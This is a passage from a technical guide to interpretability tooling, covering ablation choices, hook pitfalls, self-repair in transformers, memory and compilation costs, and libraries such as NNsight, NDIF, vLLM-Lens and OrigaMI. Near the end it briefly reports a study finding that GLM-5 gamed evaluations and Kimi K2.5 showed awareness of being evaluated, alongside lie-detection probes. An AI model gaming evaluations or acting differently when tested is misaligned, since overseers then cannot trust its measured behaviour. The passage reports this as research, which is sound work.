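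Even the identity test can fail when a GPU's TF32 mode is on. In this mode, recent NVIDIA GPUs use only the first 10 bits of each number's fraction, so multiplying by an identity matrix can change the values. PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplications by default, but many training scripts turn it on.

Once the difference is clearly a bug, the quickest way to find it is to compare activations layer by layer and look for the first mismatch. If the embeddings already differ, the copy may lack a scaling factor that Gemma applies to them. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the usual cause is a wrong number of key and value heads.

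### Copies that differed from the original

Re-implemented models have had such mismatches before. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer named matching Hugging Face's logits as one of two main problems with adding models, and planned to require proof of a match for each new one. According to the later release notes for version 2.2.0, which Safety CLI reproduces, the update "greatly improves model accuracy across the board" and everyone should install it immediately. One of its changes made the MLP match Hugging Face's exactly. Experiments on earlier versions therefore measured slightly different models. Most of their conclusions probably still hold, but experiments whose results depend on small differences between logits are worth rerunning.

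TransformerLens version 3 wraps the original code, and its announcement describes a test suite that compares every adapter's outputs with the Hugging Face model. But its compatibility mode changes the logits by design. According to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, one step subtracts a mean from the final matrix, which shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount. This doesn't change the probabilities, so log-probabilities are better for comparison in this case. Setting `no_processing=True` keeps the old hook names and leaves the weights unchanged.

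The same problem affects anyone who finds a behaviour in one program and studies it in another. vLLM, a library for fast text generation, has its own versions of popular models. A reply in the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment* calls small differences from Hugging Face "somewhat expected", especially in 16-bit formats, because the model code and GPU routines differ.

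### Errors that raise no warning

**A hook that never fires.** PyTorch's attention layer, `nn.MultiheadAttention`, reads the weights of its `out_proj` module but never calls it, so a hook on `out_proj` does nothing. Calling `module.forward(x)` instead of `module(x)` also skips the hooks. A counter catches both:

```python
calls = 0

def zero_output(module, inputs, output):
    global calls
    calls += 1
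    return torch.zeros_like(output)

handle = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(zero_output)
model(ids)
assert calls == 1
handle.remove()
```

A hook may also fire on a tensor that later code replaces. The counter still increments, but an edit with a known effect won't produce that effect.

torch.fx fixes other settings at capture besides the dropout flag mentioned earlier. If the model's code contains `if self.use_mlp:`, changing `use_mlp` after capture affects the original model but not the captured graph. Settings should have their final values before capture, and the comparison with the original should use those same values.

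Hugging Face loads models in evaluation mode, with dropout off. But a new PyTorch module starts in training mode, and assigning it to a model doesn't change that. A replacement MLP that contains dropout will therefore zero random activations until someone calls `model.eval()` again. Running the same prompt twice will reveal the problem, because the outputs will differ by far more than rounding error.

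If the key-value cache used during generation comes from an unedited run, later tokens attend to unedited keys and values, so the edit doesn't affect them.

The cache can also change what the same editing code does. Suppose a hook zeroes an MLP's output at `[:, -1]`, the last position. With a cache, every token that was last at some step keeps the effects of the edit in its stored keys and values. Without one, the model recomputes all the tokens at each step and the hook edits only the newest, so the earlier tokens lose the edit's effects. Generating a few tokens both ways shows whether the difference matters. This comparison needs a tolerance too, because the logits won't agree exactly even without an edit, as a GPT-2 user found in *Why if use cache in gpt2 model from transformers*. Penzai's *gemma from scratch* builds a text generator that supports both caching and editing.

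**Shared weights.** GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed its input tokens and to compute the logits. Zeroing the row for "Paris" in order to remove its logit also erases the embedding, so the model can no longer read "Paris" in a prompt. The test `model.lm_head.weight is model.transformer.wte.weight` returns `True` for GPT-2. Giving the final layer its own copy before the edit separates them:

```python
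head = model.lm_head
head.weight = torch.nn.Parameter(head.weight.detach().clone())
```

### What to put in a component's place

A correctly implemented ablation can still mislead, because its result depends on the value that replaces the component's output. The table shows four choices of this value for the MLP in our block, on the input x = (1, 2). The MLP normally outputs (1.5, 3) on x and (1.5, 4) on the other input, x' = (2, 1).

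| Ablation | New MLP output | Block output | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | Zero means "no information" to later layers |
| Mean of both inputs | (1.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 5.5) | The average is a neutral value that later layers can handle |
| Noise, here (0.4, −0.5) added | (1.9, 2.5) | (2.9, 4.5) | The noise is large enough to hide the information but not to break the model |
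| Resample from x' | (1.5, 4) | (2.5, 6) | The other input lacks the information under study |

The MLP's first output is 1.5 on both inputs, so it carries no information about which input the block received. Zero ablation still sets it to 0. If later layers rely on the constant 1.5, the model may get much worse for a reason unrelated to the task.

Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the mean can be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a neuron that is always 0 or 10. The mean also preserves whatever the prompts have in common, so averaging over prompts about capital cities won't remove the information that the question is about a capital.

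Resampling uses an activation that the model actually produced, but it brings in information from another prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation. On average, the replacements removed the layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effects of individual replacements varied a lot.

Papers also use these names differently. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean ablation" for making an attention head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. The head then outputs an average over the current prompt instead of over a dataset, so it can still pass on some of the prompt's content.

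Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these values on one scale. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a component has the value a on one prompt and a' on the other, the dose of any replacement value v is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of a and a', and Δ is a' − a. The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the other prompt's value −1.

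For the second entry of our MLP's output, a is 3 and a' is 4, so m is 3.5 and Δ is 1. Zero ablation has a dose of 2 · 3.5 / 1 = 7. The researcher meant to remove the difference between the two inputs, but zero is further from 4 than the original 3 was. On another pair of prompts, zero could have a very different dose. Researchers who want to remove a specific difference should work out the dose first or use the midpoint. Conclusions about broader questions are worth checking with at least two kinds of ablation.

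### The Hydra effect

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation and hide its effect. The best-known early evidence of this "Hydra effect" is a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the most likely next token by multiplying the layer's output by the final matrix, with the normalisation factor held fixed. They then ablated one attention layer and measured the others again. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less.

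At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the ablated layer had contributed 10, later layers would add back about 7, and the output would fall by about 3. The response grew roughly in proportion to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

An earlier study had found similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout during training caused them. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They guessed that training might occasionally break components and favor models that can compensate, but they didn't test this.

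### Newer explanations of self-repair

Researchers now usually call this self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. They found that part of it comes from normalisation, because removing a component changes the scale of everything that remains.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is already happening in the normal run. They model the contribution of a later unit r, such as a neuron, to the model's answer as

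E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

where own_r and γ_r are constants and λ is the dose applied to an earlier component. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. In the normal run, with λ = 1, the unit contributes −2 and works against the answer. At λ = 0 it contributes 1, which supports the answer. It appears to have stepped in to help, but it follows the same formula throughout. They call a unit with a negative γ_r a counterweight.

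The test used true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

This is good evidence against a hidden emergency mechanism in these units. It is weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights connect them to words for "true" and "false", and the relationship is linear only for doses between −1 and 1.

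*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that even in ordinary runs, each layer tends to partly cancel the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averages about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. The size of this correction depends on the strength of the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer also removes some of the correction that follows it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so ablation results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

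Some backup heads become much more active after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 Small, where the task is to complete a sentence with the right name. The head's direct contribution to the correct name rises from 0.07 in the normal run to 0.21 after the researchers remove the main heads for the task. Anyone who scored heads only in the normal run would probably dismiss it. But it already attends strongly to the correct name in that run, so attention patterns can help find backup heads before any ablation.

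An edit can also trigger backup heads indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the prompt. Removing these heads completely makes backup heads contribute more. Removing only their direct input to selected later heads leaves the backups' contribution about the same or slightly lower, so an experiment that patches only those direct edges would miss the response. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, removing ten retrieval heads one at a time steadily weakened the heads that normally suppress copied tokens, until almost no suppression was left.

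A small drop in the output therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant. Researchers should report the direct effect along with the total effect, and ablate likely backups together with the main component. Self-repair can also make a bad replacement function look good, because later layers may make up for its errors. Researchers can catch this by comparing the function's output with the original component's output on the same input, before later layers process either one.

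## Memory, compilation and speed on large models

Saving a large model's activations can take more memory than its GPUs have free. Suppose we run a model with 80 layers and an MLP width of 28,672, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, on 8 prompts of 2,048 tokens. At 2 bytes per number, the hidden activations of one MLP take

8 × 2,048 × 28,672 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.94 GB

and those of all 80 layers take about 75 GB. The weights need another 140 GB, and a high-end research GPU typically has 80 GB. The table gives the same calculation for other values in this run.

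| Value | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (8,192 numbers per token) | 0.27 GB | 21 GB |
| MLP hidden activations (28,672 per token) | 0.94 GB | 75 GB |
| Attention weights (64 heads) | 4.3 GB | 344 GB |
| Logits calculated from each layer (128,256 per token) | 4.2 GB | 336 GB |

Doubling the length of the prompts doubles three of these rows and quadruples the attention weights.

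Most experiments need only a small part of this data. This code saves the MLP's hidden activations at the last token of each prompt:

```python
saved = []

def keep_last(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(inputs[0][:, -1].clone())

for layer in model.model.layers:
    layer.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_hook(keep_last)
```

The saved values take 37 MB for all 80 layers. Without `clone()`, each saved slice would be a view of the full tensor, and PyTorch can't free the full tensor while a view of it exists. Experiments that don't need gradients should also run under `torch.no_grad()`, because PyTorch otherwise keeps many intermediate values for the backward pass.

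The last row of the table matters for the logit lens, a method that multiplies each layer's residual stream by the final matrix to see which token the model would predict at that point. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) save the vectors during generation and calculate the logits afterwards, one layer at a time, keeping only the most likely tokens. For 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, the saved vectors take 1.97 GB, while the logits for every layer would take about 31 GB.

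On Llama 3.1 8B, this method was 33 to 42 times faster than a baseline that repeats the forward pass for every layer. The model has 32 layers, so avoiding the repeated passes probably explains most of the difference. The program calculates probabilities using only the tokens it keeps, which makes them too high. For example, if it keeps only the top two tokens and their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, it reports 0.75 and 0.25.

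### Compiling again for each experiment

In eager PyTorch, changing an edit takes almost no time because Python runs the model line by line. Compiled programs run faster, but they are built for particular inputs and code. JAX recompiles a function whenever an input has a new shape or the code changes, such as when a researcher moves an edit from layer 5 to layer 6. On a large model, compilation can easily take longer than the experiment.

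Prompts of 100 different lengths can cause 100 compilations. Padding them to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens reduces this to three, but a 300-token prompt then takes up 512 positions. If the padding is at the end, `[:, -1]` selects a padding token instead of the prompt's last token.

Moving an edit doesn't require compiling a new program if its location is an input to the compiled function. Masked injection in Oryx Harvest does this by taking the masks as inputs. It adds a little computation at each site and uses memory for the masks and new values.

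### One compiled layer for the whole model

The layers of a transformer usually perform the same operations with different weights. If the code runs 80 layers in a Python loop, JAX traces and compiles 80 copies of those operations. With `jax.lax.scan`, it compiles one layer and runs it with each layer's weights in turn. This compiles much faster, but the program no longer contains a separate layer 5 that a researcher could find and edit.

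The function given to `scan` takes a carry and an input, and returns a new carry and an output. In a transformer, the carry is the residual stream, which goes from one layer to the next, and the input is the weights of the current layer. JAX stacks the outputs of all the layers into one array.

Harvest's `append` mode uses these outputs to save activations. For two copies of our block, it would return the stacked MLP outputs, (1.5, 3) and (3.75, 7.5). The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that programs that do this can run out of memory on large models, because they build the whole stack even if the researcher uses only one layer. With an ordinary loop, the compiler deletes the unused values, but it couldn't do so inside a scan when the team described the problem in 2024. In our 80-layer example, asking for the hidden activations of one MLP would take 75 GB of memory instead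 of 0.94 GB.

The team's solution is to put the saved value in the carry. It starts as zeros, and the program overwrites it only at the requested layer:

```python
@jax.jit
def run(x, w1s, w2s, scales, wanted):
    def layer(carry, inputs):
        x, saved = carry
        i, w1, w2, scale = inputs
        out = w2 @ jnp.maximum(w1 @ x, 0.)
        saved = jax.lax.cond(i == wanted, lambda: out, lambda: saved)
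        return (x + scale * out, saved), None

    steps = (jnp.arange(len(w1s)), w1s, w2s, scales)
    start = (x, jnp.zeros_like(x))
    (x, saved), _ = jax.lax.scan(layer, start, steps)
    return x, saved
```

- `w1s` and `w2s` contain the weights of all the layers, stacked.
- `wanted` is the number of the layer to save, counting from zero.
- `scales` has one number per layer, which multiplies that layer's MLP output. We have added this to show an edit as well.

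With x = (1, 2), scales of (1, 1) and `wanted = 1`, this returns the normal output, (6.25, 12.5), and the second MLP's output, (3.75, 7.5). With scales of (2, 2), it doubles both MLPs' outputs and returns (16, 32), as in our earlier example. JAX compiles the function once for both runs because only the input values differ.

Each saved layer needs its own array in the carry, so memory grows with the number of requested layers rather than the depth of the model. In the team's preliminary tests on medium-sized models such as Pythia 12B, the program compiled several times faster, apparently compared with an ordinary loop, and ran at about the same speed.

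**CUDA graphs.** Starting each GPU routine from Python takes time, so inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which serve a model to many users at once, record the sequence of routines for several batch sizes and replay it later. NVIDIA calls such a recording a CUDA graph. Its shapes and memory addresses are fixed, and it is too low-level for a user to find an attention head or an MLP in it.

Python code in a hook runs when the engine records a CUDA graph but not when it replays the graph, so a new hook requires a new recording. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that restarting vLLM for such a change took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B, and that recording accounted for about 70% of that time. Running without CUDA graphs avoids the wait but makes text generation much slower.

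### Fused attention

FlashAttention, the usual fused kernel for attention, saves time and memory by never storing the full matrix of attention weights. It reads the keys in blocks and keeps a running sum of the exponentiated scores. Suppose the exponentiated scores for one query are 3 and 1 in the first block, and 4 and 2 in the second. The sum is 4 after the first block and 10 after the second, so the attention weights are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The kernel computes the final sum of 10 only after it has added the first block's contribution to its output and discarded that block's scores.

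The usual fix is to switch to attention written as separate operations, but this is slower and, in our example, needs a 4.3 GB temporary tensor in each layer.

A researcher who only wants to read the attention weights can save the queries and keys instead and calculate the weights later. In our example, the queries and keys take 0.3 GB per layer. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that does this. In one of the paper's examples, a configuration file lists 41 heads of an IBM model and specifies that only the last token's query is saved, so the program recalculates only one row of weights per head.

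FlashInspect, a modified version of FlashAttention by Blum and colleagues, saves every weight above a threshold during the normal calculation. With a threshold of 0.25, our example works like this:

1. After the first block, the sum is 4 and the provisional weights are 0.75 and 0.25. FlashInspect keeps both.
2. After the second block, the sum is 10 and the new weights are 0.4 and 0.2. It keeps the 0.4.
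3. It recalculates the three it kept using the final sum, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and drops the 0.1.

The sum can only grow as the kernel reads more keys, so each weight can only fall, and FlashInspect can't miss a weight that ends up above the threshold. Each query's weights add up to 1, so at most four can be 0.25 or more, however long the prompt is.

Blum and colleagues tested FlashInspect on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens. The average time between generated tokens rose by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% when they recalculated the attention weights separately. But FlashInspect misses attention that a head spreads thinly over many tokens. It also only reports the attention weights, so an experiment that changes them still needs an attention implementation written as separate operations.

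### Quantised layers

Quantisation saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 70 GB at 8 bits each, instead of 140 GB at 16. A common method stores each weight as an integer between −127 and 127 and keeps one scale for each row of the matrix. If the largest weight in a row is 1, the layer stores a weight of 0.3 as 38 and uses 38/127, about 0.2992.

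Quantised layers call special GPU routines that torch.compile often can't trace, so graphpatch includes a hand-written graph for 8-bit layers. That graph creates a full-size copy of the layer's weight matrix while the layer runs, which temporarily uses up the memory that quantisation saved. Each storage format also needs its own hand-written graph.

Editing a quantised layer's input or output is much easier, since a hook can do it without tracing the layer. A researcher can also load the original 16-bit model, which takes twice as much memory as the 8-bit version. They should then check that both versions show the behaviour under study, because rounding errors from quantisation change the model slightly.

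### Models split across GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU needs several, and tensor parallelism is the usual way to split it. Each GPU holds part of every weight matrix. In our block, GPU 0 could hold the first row of W1 and the first column of W2, and GPU 1 the second row and column. For x' = (2, 1), they calculate:

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution to the MLP's output | (1.5, 3) | (0, 1) |

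The GPUs then add their contributions together, an operation called all-reduce, and both continue with the correct output, (1.5, 4).

A hook that reads GPU 0 before the addition gets (1.5, 3), which has the right shape but the wrong values. If the researcher tests only x = (1, 2), the mistake doesn't show, because the second hidden unit is 0 for that input and GPU 0's contribution is the whole output.

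Edits can also give wrong results. Suppose we want to add (1, 0) to the MLP's output. If the hook runs on both GPUs before their partial outputs are summed, the vector is added twice and the result is (3.5, 4) instead of (2.5, 4). After the sum, the hook has to run on both GPUs, since otherwise they would continue with different values.

The simplest remedy is to read and edit values only where every GPU has a complete copy. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering report from an interpretability company, describes this approach for a model split over eight GPUs. Goodfire's engineers save the residual stream after each MLP's contribution is added, so they need no code to assemble the vectors.

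The MLP's hidden activations are split across the GPUs. With eight GPUs, each has 3,584 of the 28,672 entries in our example. To zero entry 10,000, the code has to convert that index to entry 2,832 on GPU 2, counting entries and GPUs from zero. If a replacement function needs the whole vector, the GPUs first have to send each other their parts, which takes time and memory.

JAX automates much of the work of running a model across several devices. A Penzai tutorial splits Gemma 7B's weights over the available devices when it loads them, and most operations then work on the split arrays as if they were whole. An edit to the model can still be slow if it requires JAX to move a lot of data between devices.

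Very large models often use pipeline parallelism as well, which puts different layers on different GPUs. An edit in layer 60 that uses a value from layer 3 then has to copy that value to another GPU, or even to another computer.

### Sharing a loaded model

Loading a large model takes time, and getting it to run on several GPUs takes expertise, so it makes sense for researchers to share one running copy. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that Anthropic built for this. A researcher started a server by giving it the path to a model, connected to it from a notebook, and sent Python functions to run at named points in the forward pass. The server ran one process per GPU and collected the results from all of them.

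The functions could also summarise activations on the server. For example, to find the ten tokens that activate each neuron most strongly, a function updated a top-ten list as millions of examples ran through the model. Returning every activation to the researcher would have been orders of magnitude slower.

Garcon let several people use the same server and kept each connection's saved data separate. But it ran any Python code they sent, so one user could in principle interfere with another's experiment. This is acceptable among colleagues at one company but would be unsafe for a public service.

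NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a public service for researchers, led by a team at Northeastern University with US government funding. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built it because researchers were mostly studying weak models. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%.

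NDIF runs NNsight experiments on models that it has already loaded. The researcher only has to add one argument:

```python
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    ...
```

NDIF prevents users from changing the shared weights by giving them copies of the parameters. Its largest model is Llama-3.1-405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The model's weights take up about 810 GB at 16 bits each, so running it privately would require at least eleven 80 GB GPUs.

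### The NNsight benchmarks

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NNsight with three other PyTorch libraries on a computer with four H100 GPUs. The task was activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. The times are in seconds.

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
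|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

All four libraries patched the two larger models at nearly the same speed. TransformerLens was slower on GPT2-XL and took at least twice as long to load each model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. These measurements date from 2024, before version 3 of TransformerLens began to run Hugging Face's code.

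They also compared local runs with NDIF on the OPT models, a family from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while the models were already loaded on NDIF. Sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, and remote execution was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Waiting for other users' jobs could reduce this advantage.

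A third test compared NDIF with Petals, which splits a model among volunteers' computers. Private copies of both systems ran on a single A6000 GPU, with a network speed of about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast for ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back, whereas NDIF edits them on the server and returns only the result. At 60 MB per second, the 75 GB of activations in our first example would take 21 minutes to transfer, while the 37 MB from the last tokens would take less than a second.

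### Interventions in inference engines

The NNsight benchmarks time one pass over a batch of prompts, in which the GPU does a lot of work for each routine that Python starts. When a model generates text, each pass adds only one token per prompt, so the time Python takes to start the routines matters much more, and inference engines have a large advantage.

Blum and colleagues measured how much steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour, slows down Llama-3.1-8B on A100 GPUs. Compared with unmodified vLLM, the average time per token was 2.5 times as long with NNsight, 5.4 times as long with TransformerLens, and 1.2% longer with their own system, OrigaMI. All three made the same edit to a single layer, so the difference comes mainly from how they run the rest of the model.

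Editing inside an engine is harder than editing with ordinary hooks, partly because the engine combines tokens from many requests into one long tensor. If it combines a 3-token prompt with a 5-token prompt, the tensor has eight rows, and the prompts' last tokens are in rows 2 and 7, counting from zero. An edit to row −1 therefore affects only the second prompt. Engines also split long prompts into pieces that run at different times.

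Engines also often calculate the keys and values for a piece of text once and reuse them for every request that starts with that text. An edited request could then attend to unedited keys, or an unedited request to edited ones. Turning this feature off fixes the problem, but the engine then has to process the shared text again for each request.

*vLLM-Lens* (2026), a plug-in for reading and steering the residual stream, uses the engine's records to match rows to requests. When a model runs with tensor parallelism, the plug-in adds steering vectors on every GPU but saves activations from only one, since all of them have the same residual stream.

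The developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B on one GPU and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM when vLLM saved no activations.

These ratios probably favour vLLM-Lens, because its developers had tuned it on the same cluster and used default settings for the other libraries. In a provisional test, an unreleased version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. Most of the large gap to NNsight therefore came from a fixable problem in one version, so testing the current releases would be a better way to choose a library now.

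**vLLM Hook.** Ko and colleagues build their operations for saving and steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. Users can also install ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these work only when the engine runs without CUDA graphs. vLLM has its own connector for exporting hidden states. IBM's project page, *vLLM Hook*, reports significantly lower latency than with the connector when the user needs only the last token. In that case, vLLM Hook's latency doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

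**OrigaMI**, by Blum and colleagues, compiles each edit into the engine before the engine starts. A user specifies the layers, one of eight kinds of site within a layer, and an optional condition. In one example, the model compares its activations in layer 12 with a stored vector and, if they are similar enough, adds a steering vector in layers 15 to 23. The GPU stores the result of the comparison and reads it in the later layers, so the engine doesn't need to return to Python. As with `scales` in the JAX example, the choice of edit is data instead of code.

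With OrigaMI, throughput fell by an average of 1.84% across nine kinds of edit and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Users can switch edits on and off in microseconds, even for individual requests. But someone has to choose hook locations by hand for each new architecture, and adding an edit that wasn't loaded at startup requires restarting the engine. OrigaMI is therefore better for running a finished method on many prompts than for trying out new ideas.

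Larger replacement functions take substantial time and memory even in a fast engine. One sparse autoencoder increased the average time per token by 2.6 to 9.1%, depending on the model, and five increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%. The autoencoders also leave less memory for the key-value cache. On Llama-3.1-70B, five of them took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, and the engine could process about 35 requests at once, compared with about 50 after they were removed from memory.

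### Models with a trillion parameters

The largest models in these reports have about a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, and needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang to save them and processed 14,000 tokens per second on a computer with eight GPUs. The whole job would take about 60 hours on one such computer, or six hours on ten. The compressed activations take up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

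To reach this speed, the engineers prevented the model from waiting for the disk:

1. During the forward pass, the GPU copies the activations to a reserved area of its own memory and continues with the next operation.
2. A separate thread moves them to the computer's main memory.
3. Another thread sorts them by document, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The engineers ran the model on existing text, so it didn't generate any tokens. They left out CUDA graphs because these help mainly with generation, and this made the code simpler. The company later built a steering system on the same code and used it to change the model's reasoning as it generated text.

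*vLLM-Lens* reports times for a smaller task on several recent models. The task was to test three lie-detection probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations, on 371 examples. Each computer used in the tests had four H100 GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
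| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

Small models aren't always a good substitute for models of this size. The vLLM-Lens developers cite 2026 work by Read and colleagues, who found that GLM-5 gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated, but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

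Both trillion-parameter projects work with the residual stream, which is the easiest value to access in a split model. Replacing an attention head or a function inside an MLP at this scale would require new engine code, although the vLLM-Lens developers say coding agents can add more hooks fairly easily.
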